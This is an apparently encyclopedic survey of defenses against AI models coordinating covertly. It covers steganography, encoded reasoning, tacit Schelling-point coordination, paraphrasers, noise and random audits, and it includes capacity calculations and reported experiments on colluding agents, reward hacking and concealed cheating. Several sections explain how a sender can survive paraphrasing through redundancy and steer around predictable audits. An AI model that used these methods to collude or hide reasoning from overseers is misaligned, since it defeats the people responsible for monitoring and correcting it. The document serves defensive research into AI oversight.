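# Randomized perturbation of model outputs as a defense against hidden coordination

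## Hidden coordination and four ways to disturb it

Randomized perturbation is a family of defenses against hidden coordination, in which AI models act together or pass information in a way their overseers cannot see. One way to do this is steganography, which hides a message inside text, images or behavior that looks ordinary. An overseer can try to find such messages, or can use one of four kinds of randomized perturbation: randomly rewriting the models' outputs, generating them again, adding noise to them, or checking a sample of them without the models being able to predict which ones.

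These defenses matter more as developers let models read each other's work. Companies now run hundreds or thousands of copies of one language model at once. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used an internal package registry as a message board.

### The prisoners and the warden

The standard way of thinking about hidden messages comes from a 1984 paper by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but all their letters pass through a warden. He delivers letters that look harmless and puts both prisoners in solitary confinement if he detects a cipher, so they have to hide the plan inside innocent-looking text. According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), the story was a ruse to interest academics in a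 problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report the number of missiles but could not secretly reveal their location.

When AI models fill these roles, Alice is the sender, Bob is the receiver and the warden is the defender. The payload is the hidden information, measured in bits.

A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active warden changes them whether or not he has found anything. Postal censors have often been active, deleting lovers' X's and moving the hands of watches in parcels. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford note in *Provably Secure Steganography* that some censors in the Second World War cut innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random. Anderson and Petitcolas retell the best-known case, in which a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a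 telegram and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The reply revealed that the choice between the two synonyms mattered, even though the censor had not broken any code.

Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed that "can" stands for 0 and "is able to" stands for 1. Wherever either would fit in her letter, Alice's choice carries one bit. Twenty such places carry twenty bits, enough to pick out one of about a million prearranged messages. The warden then copies out the letter, tossing a coin at each of these places to choose between the two phrases. The wording Bob receives there now depends only on the coin, so he reads each bit correctly half the time, no better than guessing.

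Information theory expresses this as mutual information, the amount by which seeing the word W reduces Bob's uncertainty about the bit M:

I(M; W) = H(M) − H(M | W)

Here H(M) is his uncertainty before he sees the word, and H(M | W) is his uncertainty afterwards. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the untouched letter gives him 1 − 0 = 1 bit. After the coin toss it gives him 1 − 1 = 0 bits, although the letter still means the same thing.

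Randomness is useful when the warden doesn't know which choices carry the signal and can't reduce a whole language to one standard wording. If he knew the signal was in the choice between "can" and "is able to", he could remove it without a coin by always writing "can". Swapping every "can" for "is able to" and vice versa would change about twice as many places as the coin does but remove nothing, because Bob could learn to read the code backwards. Anderson and Petitcolas give two conditions under which the warden can replace the usable redundancy in a letter with noise and block the channel completely. His model of the communication must be as good as the prisoners', and the redundancy must separate cleanly from the content. The second condition is harder to meet for text, because a payload carried by the letter's content rather than its wording survives a faithful rewrite.

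### Signals that no reader can find

A warden has reason to rewrite even a letter in which he has found nothing, because a good enough code leaves nothing to find. The strictest definition of security in steganography, which Christian Cachin proposed in 1998, compares the probability distribution of ordinary texts with that of texts containing a hidden message. A scheme is perfectly secure if the two distributions are identical, so that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the distance between them, is zero. In that case, as Wang and Moulin note in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, no statistical test can reliably detect the message.

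Earlier schemes of this kind worked only for special distributions, but *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) gave a method for any distribution that sender and receiver both know. A language model draws each next word at random from a list of probabilities. If it gives "can" and "is able to" equal chances, the choice between them is like a coin toss. Alice encrypts her payload with a secret key that Bob also holds, producing bits that look random, and uses the next bit to choose the wording. Each wording still appears half the time. Even if the warden knows the model and the method, he can't distinguish her output from an innocent model's without the key.

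Most word choices are not fifty-fifty, so the general method needs a coupling, a joint distribution that ties the encrypted bits to the words while each side keeps its original frequencies. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. When they tested their method on GPT-2 (an early language model), an audio model and an image model, the divergence they measured was about the size of rounding error.

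Hopper and colleagues had already proved a related result for a warden with limited computing power. Steganography can be made undetectable to him if and only if the sender can draw samples of ordinary communication and one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes they exist. The methods have also become practical. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares six provably secure ways of hiding messages in generated text, four of which leave the model's word probabilities unchanged.

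All these guarantees apply only to a warden who reads the text without editing it. In the scheme of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, Bob decodes by recomputing the probabilities that Alice's model had at each word, so he needs the text exactly as she wrote it. Changing one word near the beginning can prevent him from correctly decoding everything after it. A code that is impossible to detect may therefore be easy to disrupt, which is the main argument for disturbing text that looks clean. The argument is incomplete because Hopper and colleagues also constructed a scheme that survives limited tampering.

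### Messages, encoded reasoning and tacit coordination

The prison story fits best when one instance of a model sends a message to another. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models and kept both kinds of warden. Passive monitors read the agents' channels, and active ones can also inject messages or alter an agent's state. They point out that a model can come to collude in secret without any wish to deceive. Suppose its objective is the sum of a main goal and a penalty for getting caught colluding. Hidden collusion serves the goal as well as open collusion does but avoids the penalty, so it scores highest, and training that rewards the score will favor it.

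Sender and receiver must share quite a lot for this. Motwani and colleagues list the set of symbols, the rule for encoding and the rule for decoding. Perfectly secure schemes also need the same sampling settings and a secret key as long as the message. That sounds as if the prisoners had to meet before their arrest, but there are substitutes for a meeting:

- Joint training can supply a code. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which agents trained together settled on arbitrary conventions that outsiders did not share.
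- Copies of one model may hit on the same signal unprompted. Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, gave a sender two words and had it describe both, after which an isolated copy had to tell from the descriptions which word was the target. The two had agreed on no signal beforehand. Pairs from the same model family did this better than mixed pairs.
- Even the secret key is sometimes unnecessary. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, notes that capable agents can do without one if the channel leaves enough freedom of choice.

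In encoded reasoning, the same model writes and reads the hidden message. Many models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes an answer, and overseers read it to see what the model is doing. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) describes how a model could store an intermediate step in its choice of a word or phrase, then decode that step later and reach a better answer than it could have reached directly. The sender and receiver don't have to arrange a code in advance, since they have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same text. But human writing contains almost no encoded reasoning to imitate, so a model would have to discover it during training. Roger and Greenblatt think this could happen where training rewards correct answers but penalizes some of the visible steps that lead to them.

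Tacit coordination happens without any messages. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match. If they guessed at random, they would match once in a hundred tries on average. People do much better because they tend to pick numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. Economists call these focal points or Schelling points, after Thomas Schelling. The players only need to share a sense of what stands out, and copies of one model get that from their common weights and prompt.

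Tan and colleagues measured how often copies of a model choose the same title for a wiki page when they have no list of pages to consult. If a share p of the copies picks a given title, two copies both pick it with probability p², so the chance that they match is the sum of p² over all titles. For two openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B, this chance was 0.30 and 0.64, but it was only 0.054 for one copy of each. The copies then used the pages where they had met to share quiz answers, which the rules forbade. Their tacit choice of a title had opened a channel for ordinary messages, so the cases sometimes overlap in practice.

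### Paraphrasing, resampling, noise and audits

A paraphraser is a model that rewrites a text in other words and is meant to keep its meaning. Placed between sender and receiver, it randomizes the wording, mainly to destroy any hidden signal. To disrupt encoded reasoning, the defender has to paraphrase part of the chain of thought before the model finishes it, then let the model continue from the new version. Roger and Greenblatt argue for using a weaker, trusted model, since a paraphraser that could read the code might preserve it. In most of their experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the output of the stronger GPT-4. Paraphrasing can also expose a signal. If a model's answers get worse after a rewrite that kept the meaning, the model was probably relying in part on the original wording. This test requires a careful paraphraser, because a rewrite that drops a reasoning step could also make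 the answers worse.

Resampling means discarding an output, or part of it, and drawing it again at random before anything reaches the receiver. Whether this destroys a signal depends on where the payload is encoded. In a perfectly secure scheme, the payload is encoded in the random draw itself, so a fresh draw with the defender's own random numbers erases it. If a model has instead learned to favor one word whenever the secret bit is 1, the payload is encoded in the probabilities, and a second draw from the same model will probably produce the same word. The defender then has to draw from a different model that has access to neither the secret nor the code. Repeated draws can also help reveal a signal, because they show what the model usually writes at that point and make an odd choice easier to notice.

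Noise injection makes small random changes to an output, its timing or its numbers. Like paraphrasing, it acts on the channel, but it doesn't require understanding the content. Anderson and Petitcolas deleted random samples from audio recordings and duplicated a similar number of others. In classical music, they could do this to one sample in 500 before anyone in their laboratory heard a difference, which was enough to confuse a typical scheme for hiding marks in sound. Often noise only lowers the channel capacity, the maximum amount of hidden information that can get through reliably. How much this helps depends on the secret, since, as Schroeder de Witt warns, a single bit is enough to convey a damaging yes-or-no fact.

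A random audit leaves outputs unchanged and selects some at random for a thorough check, possibly after the message has arrived. Its main aim is deterrence. In the terms of Motwani and colleagues, audits raise the expected penalty for collusion, including in cases nobody checks. This requires a check that can distinguish outputs that involve collusion from those that don't. Reading the text more closely cannot do this against perfectly secure steganography, so the auditor has to examine something else, such as the computation that produced the text. Audits and perturbation also work together. Hopper and colleagues cite US Department of Defense guidance on covert channels in computer systems, which recommends limiting a channel's bandwidth and auditing its use where closing it would cost too much.

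Tacit coordination is hard to disturb because a paraphraser has no message to rewrite and an auditor who looks at one copy sees an ordinary choice. The defender has to randomize the choice or mix models that default to different choices. Tan and colleagues suggest making the copies' default titles diverge. Their formula gives a rough estimate of how much divergence is needed. Two copies that each drew one of ten titles at random would match with probability 0.1, compared with 0.64 for Gemma copies without intervention. This protection disappears in a large group. If 64 copies each post an answer under one of ten random titles, a reader who opens any one title will find an answer with probability 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9 percent. The number of titles would therefore have to grow with the number of copies.

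## How much hidden information a random change can remove

If a message is hidden in choices between phrases such as "can" and "is able to", a defense that makes every such choice by coin toss removes the whole message. A real defense will miss some of the choices, or leave many of them partly dependent on the original wording. How much information still gets through depends on how noisy the defense makes the channel, a relationship Claude Shannon worked out in 1948.

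### From payload to decoded message

The sender encodes a payload M in a text X. The defense randomly changes X into Y. The receiver sees only Y and estimates the payload as M̂. Motwani and colleagues count hidden communication as useful to the sender whenever I(M; M̂) is above zero, meaning that the estimate carries some information about the payload.

Nothing the receiver does with Y can bring back information that the defense has destroyed. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality:

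I(M; M̂) ≤ I(X; Y)

It holds for every code and for a receiver with unlimited computing power, so a defender can rely on it without knowing what the models are up to. The right-hand side still depends on how often the sender uses each possible text. Channel capacity assumes the sender's best choice:

C = max I(X; Y), over all the ways of distributing X

With a suitable code and a long enough message, a sender can make errors as rare as they like at any rate below capacity, but no code makes this possible at rates above capacity.

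In the simplest case, each choice of wording carries one hidden bit, and the defense flips it with probability p. The mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y | X). Since Y has only two possible values, H(Y) is at most 1 bit. Once X is known, the only uncertainty left is whether a flip happened, and that comes to

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, H(Y) reaches its maximum of 1, so the capacity per choice is

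C = 1 − H(p)

A coin toss keeps the old wording half the time, so a warden who tosses a coin at 20 percent of the places flips 10 percent of the bits.

| Places where the warden tosses a coin | Chance of a flip, p | Capacity per choice, in bits | Choices needed for a 100-bit payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.53 | about 190 |
| 60% | 0.3 | 0.12 | about 840 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.007 | about 14,000 |
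| All | 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |

Tossing a coin at 60 percent of the places removes 88 percent of the capacity. Let u be the share of places the warden leaves alone. Near the bottom of the table, where u is small, the capacity is roughly 0.72u², so leaving a tenth as many places alone divides the capacity by about 100.

But the leak only reaches zero when the warden misses nothing, and a patient sender can make up for a slow channel by using more choices. The fourteen thousand choices needed to send one letter could be spread over a thousand messages, with fourteen in each. That is not many messages for a company running hundreds or thousands of copies of a model. To keep the total leak under one bit across a million choices, the warden could leave at most about one choice in 850 untouched.

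These figures also assume that the receiver can't tell where the warden intervened. If the warden's replacements look different from the sender's own words, the receiver can ignore them and read the rest without error, and the capacity rises to u bits per choice. With a tenth of the places untouched, that is 0.1 bits, about fourteen times the figure in the table. Sending each reader a separate rewrite can also let more information through. Suppose 540 copies of the receiver each get their own random version of one text, at p = 0.45. Each copy reads a given bit correctly only 55 percent of the time, but if the copies can combine their readings, the majority will be right about 99 percent of the time. The warden can avoid this by rewriting the text once and sending everyone the same version.

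A short text with a long payload is a much easier case for the defender. Cohen and Lapidoth (2002), in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, use Fano's inequality, which turns a limit on information into a minimum rate of error. For a payload of k bits that the receiver gets wrong with probability Pₑ, it gives

k ≤ 1 + k·Pₑ + I(X; Y)

If a defense flips each of 20 binary choices with probability 0.45, the choices can carry at most about 0.14 bits of hidden information in total. A receiver trying to recover a 20-bit payload from them will therefore get it wrong with probability at least 0.94, whatever code the sender uses.

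### Why long texts favor the sender

A sender gets close to capacity by adding redundancy, using more choices for the payload than it would need without noise. The crudest method is repetition, in which the sender uses several choices for the same bit and the receiver takes the majority. At p = 0.1, five repetitions bring the error below 1 percent, while at p = 0.45 the same error rate takes about 540 repetitions.

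Error-correcting codes do better because each choice carries information about several payload bits. For long payloads, the best codes approach the capacity limit, which is about 138 choices per payload bit at p = 0.45.

A defender who tests a paraphraser against a code with no redundancy mostly measures how fragile that code is. If the paraphraser flips 30 percent of the hidden bits, a 20-bit payload sent with such a code will arrive intact less than once in a thousand tries. A code that reached the capacity of the same channel would need only about 170 choices to send those 20 bits. Earlier work described by Motwani and colleagues includes both fragile and robust schemes. Christ and colleagues found that watermarks built from provably secure steganography broke under even simple interference, while Baranchuk showed that error correction can protect perfectly secure steganography against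 simple paraphrasing, and against noise in images.

Redundancy lengthens the exchange and gives a monitor more text to examine. Under the square-root law, a payload that must stay undetected can grow only about as fast as the square root of the text's length. The sender and receiver also need to agree on which choice corresponds to which part of the message. A paraphraser that merges two sentences or drops a clause can make the receiver lose count, an effect the formula 1 − H(p) omits. A signal carried by an average over the whole text, such as a slight general preference for one kind of wording, doesn't depend on counting. It survives in proportion to how much of the preference remains after the rewrite.

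The capacity figures also assume long messages. Liu and Li (2026), in *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels*, point out that the usual results let the message length go to infinity, so that the noise evens out, while real data packets can be quite short. Their own results cover a channel that the sender uses only once. For short payloads, capacity underestimates how many choices the sender needs. At p = 0.45, repeating a single yes-or-no answer until it is 99 percent reliable takes 540 choices, compared with the 138 calculated from capacity.

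### What an ideal paraphraser leaves

The payloads considered so far are hidden in the wording of a text, which the warden can change at random. Motwani and colleagues bound how much information can be hidden in a text's meaning. They prove that capacity under an ideal paraphraser is at most the model's semantic entropy, their term for its freedom to choose what to say.

The proof splits writing into two steps. Given a prompt x, the model first draws a meaning φ from a distribution h(x) over the things it might say. It then draws a wording σ for that meaning. Motwani and colleagues assume that the two steps together produce the same texts, with the same frequencies, as the model itself. An ideal paraphraser now swaps σ for a new wording σ′ that has no connection with the old one except through φ. The payload can therefore reach the receiver only by way of the meaning:

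M → φ → σ′

Motwani and colleagues treat the last step as obvious, but it is the data processing inequality again. The new text can't carry more about the payload than it carries about the meaning, and it can't carry more about the meaning than the meaning contains:

I(M; σ′) ≤ I(φ; σ′) ≤ H(h(x))

If a model chooses among eight equally likely texts, made up of four meanings with two wordings each, its choice can carry 3 bits of hidden information, 2 in the meaning and 1 in the wording. An ideal paraphraser removes the bit in the wording and leaves the 2 bits in the meaning. If only one answer is acceptable, as when someone asks whether 91 is prime, the semantic entropy is zero and the paraphraser removes all the hidden information.

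Agents at work usually have more freedom than that. An agent that reports five finished tasks can list them in 120 orders, and its choice of order can convey 6.9 bits if all are equally likely. The defender could shuffle the list, but sometimes the order is meaningful. Motwani and colleagues describe an agent whose order of work depends on events the overseer can't observe, so the overseer can't tell whether a given order is innocent. Changing it could leave the agents with different ideas of what has happened so far.

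Motwani and colleagues think that no sender reaches this upper bound on average in practice, for two reasons. First, readers can't always recover the meaning of a text. In their example, "she has wings" could describe a bird or be a metaphor, and a receiver that misreads it loses part of the payload even though the paraphraser made no error. Second, practical steganography wastes some of the available entropy.

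The bound depends on the semantic entropy of the sender's actual outputs, which may differ from that of an honest model's outputs. Suppose an honest model recommends one plan nine times out of ten and another plan otherwise. Its semantic entropy is 0.47 bits. A colluding model that recommends each plan half the time has a semantic entropy of 1 bit and can send a full bit through the same ideal paraphraser. The theorem still holds, but a defender who had measured the honest model would have underestimated the leak by about half. Anyone who counts recommendations could eventually notice the change, however.

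Real paraphrasers also keep some of the original wording, while the theorem assumes they keep none. The hidden information that gets through could therefore exceed the semantic entropy, so only measurement can determine the remaining capacity.

### The game between hider and attacker

A heavier rewrite removes more of the payload but also damages the text more. *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding* (Moulin and O'Sullivan, 2003) models this trade-off as a game between a hider and an attacker. The names come partly from copyright protection, where the hider is an owner who puts a mark in a recording and the attacker is a pirate who tries to remove it. In hidden coordination, the sender is the hider and the defender is the attacker.

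The hider takes an ordinary signal S, called the host, and may distort it by at most D₁ to produce X. The attacker may distort X by at most D₂ to produce Y. The hider moves first, and Cohen and Lapidoth assume that the attacker then knows the whole method except the secret key K. The value of the game is the hiding capacity:

C = max over hiding strategies, min over attacks, of I(U; Y | K) − I(U; S | K)

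Here U is the codeword that represents the payload. The first term is what the receiver learns about U from the disturbed signal. The second is the capacity lost by fitting U to a host that the sender didn't choose.

The best attack is a form of lossy compression, as O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger had found for a first version of the game in *Information theoretic analysis of steganography* (1998). This makes sense because a good compressor discards the details that nobody would miss, which is where a careful hider puts the payload.

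Cohen and Lapidoth solved the game for a host whose values follow a bell curve, with distortion measured as the average squared change. If the attacker only adds random noise, the capacity per value is

C = ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂)

With equal budgets, the capacity is half a bit per value. Adding more noise lowers the capacity but never brings it to zero. A better attacker shrinks the signal first and then adds less noise, for the same total distortion. With a host of power 1, D₁ = 0.01 and D₂ = 0.5, plain noise leaves 0.014 bits per value and the better attack leaves about 0.007. Even the better attack brings the capacity to zero only if D₂ is at least (σ + √D₁)², where σ² is the power of the host, and that much distortion is enough to replace the whole signal with a blank.

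The defender can remove much more hidden information when ordinary signals take only a few values. Cohen and Lapidoth consider a host signal in which every value is either +σ or −σ. The defender rounds each value to the nearer of the two, so hidden information survives only if the sender moves a value at least halfway to the other. If the sender's and defender's budgets are each 1 percent of the host's power, rounding leaves at most 0.08 bits per value, compared with about half a bit for the bell-curve host. Putting text into a standard format similarly removes small variations without changing anything a reader needs.

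In their game, a defender also gains nothing over long messages by keeping its method secret, because the capacity is the same whether or not the receiver knows the attack. Only the defender's random draws have to stay unpredictable. Liu and Li also assume that the receiver knows only a set of attacks that the defender might use. The performance they can guarantee for the sender gets worse as this set grows, so a varied defense may help against short messages. But their result only guarantees the sender a minimum performance, so it doesn't prove that the loss is unavoidable.

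A hidden channel can have zero capacity and still deliver most of its messages. If the rules limit the attacker's distortion only on average across many messages, the attacker can blank out a few at random and leave the others alone. Cohen and Lapidoth prove that this brings the capacity to zero, because the definition requires errors to become vanishingly rare and the receiver can only guess at a blank message. With a host of power 1 and both budgets at 0.01, blanking fewer than one message in a hundred is enough, and the rest arrive untouched. Similarly, if a defender thoroughly rewrites a random tenth of all messages, nine payloads in ten still get through, and a sender that repeats a payload in three messages fails only once in a thousand tries.

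When a sender can make only limited changes to a text, the capacity it loses depends partly on what the receiver knows. Suppose the sender may change only a tenth of the hidden bits in an existing text, and the defense flips each bit with probability 0.1. If the receiver knows the original text, the capacity is H(0.18) − H(0.1), or 0.21 bits per bit position, compared with 0.53 if the sender can choose the bits freely. Barron, Chen and Wornell (2003), in *The Duality Between Information Embedding and Source Coding With Side Information*, show that capacity is lower still in the binary case if the receiver doesn't know the original, but is unaffected for Gaussian originals. A copy of the sender's model might be able to reconstruct the original from the same prompt. A model that writes its text from scratch only has to stay close to a typical style, not to an original text. Wang and Moulin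 study perfect security, the strictest form of that limit.

Squared error suits sound and images but is a poor measure for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning. Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, give each player a second limit, on how much they can change the meaning. An attacker who can't change the meaning at all, like a faithful paraphraser, can only exchange words for synonyms, so a payload hidden in the meaning survives.

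Hiding information in meaning isn't always better for the sender. There are fewer meanings than wordings, so the sender has fewer signals to choose from, and the limit on its own changes keeps it close to what the text was supposed to say. Huo and Xiang prove that when neither side may change the meaning, the capacity can't exceed that of ordinary hiding under a fair comparison. Their model gives every wording exactly one meaning, but "she has wings" has more than one. Anderson and Petitcolas wrote in 1998 of "formidable obstacles" to a general theory of information hiding, and those obstacles remain for natural language.

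### How few bits are enough

Coordination can need far less than a 100-bit payload. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that hidden messages matter because of what the receiver does with them. Simmons's prisoners, for example, wanted to use their letters to escape. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure how much a text improves the receiver's performance at some task, then subtract the improvement for a comparable model that doesn't know the code. They call the difference the steganographic gap.

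By this measure, a text in French contains no information for a reader who knows only English, however much Shannon information it holds. But a tiny payload can be very useful. One bit is enough to signal to every copy whether to go ahead with a plan they already share, and three bits are enough to specify one of eight plans.

The wiki experiment of Tan and colleagues illustrates the scale. If a defender makes copies choose at random among ten page titles, a sender needs only 3.3 bits to tell them which page to meet on. At p = 0.45, sending those bits takes about 460 choices at the capacity rate, and somewhat more because the message is so short. Once the copies have met, they can write to each other openly on the page.

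Even an unreliable bit can be useful. Repeating a bit 51 times at p = 0.45 raises the receiver's chance of guessing a yes-or-no answer correctly from 50 to about 76 percent. Whether that is enough depends on the consequences of a wrong guess. A copy may wait for 99 percent if it is likely to be caught acting alone, but it has no reason to wait if it can try again the next day. A defender can therefore limit how much text a model reads before an important decision, or make the consequences of a failed attempt worse.

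### Coordination without a channel

All of these limits concern information that passes from one model to another. Copies of one model can coordinate when none does. Let c stand for everything two copies have in common, such as their weights and their prompt. If the defender blocks every message between them, the chance that one copy does a and the other does b is

P(a, b | c) = P(a | c) × P(b | c)

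The capacity between the two copies is zero, and their choices are independent given c. But if c makes both copies very likely to choose the same action, they will usually both take it. The same holds for copies that would all act on a public event, such as a date or a news item. Each copy observes the event directly, so paraphrasing the messages between them does not stop them from acting together.

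Motwani and colleagues measured how often GPT-4, a leading model at the time, made the same choice as a copy of itself. The two copies chose the same random integer about half the time. They chose the same scheme for encoding and decoding messages in about 56 percent of trials when the scheme was simple and about 16 percent when it was complex. Tacit coordination can therefore also supply a code for later messages, so the assumption that sender and receiver share a code is easier to meet than it seems.

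This kind of coordination doesn't require a sophisticated model. Motwani and colleagues cite a study by Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learning agents, simple programs that learn by trial and error, learned to collude without any explicit way to communicate. Abada and Lambin suggest that such collusion may come from agents exploring too few alternatives, and that making them learn separately could suppress it. That would change how the agents learn without altering their messages.

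Randomness can still help if the defender applies it to the choice itself. Suppose two copies choose among k options and match with probability s, and the defender replaces each copy's choice with a uniformly random one with probability q. They then match with probability

(1 − q)²·s + [1 − (1 − q)²]/k

With a hundred options, s = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the chance that the two copies make the same choice falls from 50 percent to about 13 percent, because changing either copy's choice is enough to break the match. But half of all choices are then random, so the defender can use these settings only where any of the options would be acceptable.

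## Random audits: deterrence and recomputation

When only some options are acceptable, a defender can't randomize a model's choices but can still audit them. The prospect of an audit can deter a model from colluding, and many audits together can expose one that colludes anyway.

### When collusion stops paying

Game theorists model audits as an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to check and the other whether to cheat. If the inspector always checks, the other player never cheats and the checks are wasted effort. If the inspector then stops checking, cheating becomes worthwhile again. The solution is to check at random, just often enough that the other player gains nothing on average by cheating.

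Suppose an auditor checks a share q of all outputs, and a check exposes a hidden message with probability d. A sender that escapes gains G, while one that the auditor catches gains nothing and loses L. The expected payoff of cheating is

(1 − qd)·G − qd·L

which is zero or less when

qd ≥ G/(G + L)

If the loss is nine times the gain, the right-hand side is 0.1. An auditor whose checks expose half of the hidden messages must therefore audit 20 percent of outputs. If the checks expose fewer than one in ten, even auditing every output won't deter the model. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an honest model is sometimes penalized too. If the checks wrongly flag 10 percent of honest outputs, the audit rate must rise from 20 to about 24 percent.

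Deterrence requires auditing a smaller share of outputs when a payload needs several messages, as it may after a paraphraser has reduced how much each message can carry. Suppose the payload is useless unless all k messages escape detection. The probability that they all do is (1 − qd)ᵏ. With the same gain, loss and detection rate, auditing about 2 percent of outputs is enough for k = 10, and about 0.2 percent for k = 100. These figures are optimistic, since a message that carries less of the payload is probably harder to recognize.

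Even a weak audit will probably catch a sender who keeps sending. If each hidden message has a 3 percent chance of being caught (qd = 0.03), the auditor catches at least one of 100 with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95 percent. On average, though, about 32 messages get through before the first catch. A sender with a single yes-or-no fact to pass on needs only one message, which the audit misses 97 percent of the time.

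The penalty must also still matter after the coordination succeeds. If one message can start something the defender can't reverse, or put the models beyond punishment, L is small compared with G. If the gain were 99 times the loss, qd would have to be 0.99, so the auditor would need to check nearly everything with a nearly perfect test.

### How models respond to penalties

The formula assumes that a model weighs expected penalties. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests this by having models choose from a menu of truthful and untruthful reports about what had influenced an answer. When the menu listed the expected payoff of each report, the models almost always picked the one with the highest payoff. When they had only a description of the audit policy and had to work out the payoffs themselves, they picked the truthful report much less often, even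 where it had the highest payoff. A model may therefore fail to respond to an audit because it hasn't worked out the payoffs.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) penalized language-model agents that were already colluding. Two agents checked each other's work on Python code, and the rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log. The logs ran to thousands of characters and the channel carried 200 at a time, so agents could comply only by rejecting the work. But a correct verdict earned 10 points and most of the work was sound, so accepting usually earned the points. Once a pair had twice accepted each other's work, Cahyono saved its history and continued it under different conditions. Two of these conditions deducted 10 points for each acceptance without the full log.

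| Model | Collusive episodes, no penalty | Penalty without explanation | Penalty with an audit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The penalty without an explanation had no statistically significant effect. An audit message that named the violation worked well for one model and poorly for the other two. However, the test was mild because the penalty only cancelled the reward for a correct acceptance, so the agents had little to lose by continuing, and they had just four episodes to react.

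Results from simulated markets are mixed. In *Institutional AI* (2026), language models acted as competing firms that chose how much to produce. A system of enforced warnings, fines and suspensions reduced collusion substantially across six model configurations. It imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions in 90 runs. An unenforced written rule against collusion had small and inconsistent effects. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which firms set prices and a language model acting as warden imposed fines. The fines generally made little difference to collusion and sometimes didn't help at all. They came to only a few percent of total profit, which may have been too little to outweigh the gains from colluding.

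These experiments compare penalties with no penalties and do not vary the audit rate. Cahyono's penalty followed every breach, which amounts to setting both q and d to 1. The results therefore don't show how often an auditor would have to check agents to deter collusion.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, varied the audit rate, but for a different kind of misbehavior. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to score well with a flawed reward model, the program that grades answers during training. The Qwen model learned to raise its grades more than it improved its answers. Random audits replaced the flawed grade with a more reliable one and penalized the model if the flawed grade had been much too high.

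In Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime and punishment, deterrence depends only on the expected fine, so a 2 percent chance of a fine of 50 should deter as well as a 20 percent chance of a fine of 5. Wang and colleagues found that frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones when training a model. Judge models preferred the trained model's answers to its earlier ones 71.4 percent of the time with frequent, mild audits, 67.2 percent with rare, severe audits and 66.6 percent without audits. They attribute part of the difference to noise in training, where a few answers with huge fines dominated each update. If the same holds for collusion, a developer who audits during training can't make up for a low audit rate with harsh penalties.

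Training with penalties can also teach a model to hide its cheating. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) describes a theoretical agent with some tasks it can solve and some it can't. Once the developer penalizes cheating, the agent works honestly on the solvable tasks but conceals its cheating on the others. It admits that a task is unsolvable only if the reward for saying so is large enough. This fits the incentive for secret collusion that Motwani and colleagues derived, and it suggests that a defender should look at the task as well as the penalty. Cahyono's agents faced a character limit they couldn't meet. When Cahyono lifted the limit and planted faulty work, the colluding agents read the logs and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

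### Audits that a model can predict or corrupt

If a sender knows which outputs an auditor will check, it can put its payload in the others. A fixed rule for choosing suspicious outputs has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues also tried a targeted audit, which checked an answer whenever one reward model scored it much higher than another did. The trained model produced 3.7 percent more answers than expected just below the threshold, compared with 0.1 percent under random audits. The difference was not quite statistically significant, so it is only tentative evidence of evasion. Random audits improved the answers about as much per check as the targeted audit did. The share of answers checked stayed fixed under random audits but rose from 5 to 8.2 percent under the targeted rule as the model changed.

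A model can also steer an audit when its report affects what the auditor checks. In simulations of 600 cases, *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* compares a rule that distributes checks in proportion to the model's report with one that distributes them independently of it. Under the proportional rule, hiding influences was the best strategy in 26 to 40 percent of cases, depending on how the auditor scored reports. When the checks did not depend on the report, telling the truth was always best. When at least 10 percent of checks were guaranteed to be random, telling the truth was best in 98.4 percent of cases. A defender can therefore aim most audits at suspicious outputs as long as some remain random.

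*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* extends the idea from hiding which outputs an auditor will check to hiding whether a task is real. A misaligned agent that can't tell a test from a real task may reveal itself during a test, or behave well throughout because any task could be a test. Both effects disappear if the agent learns to recognize tests.

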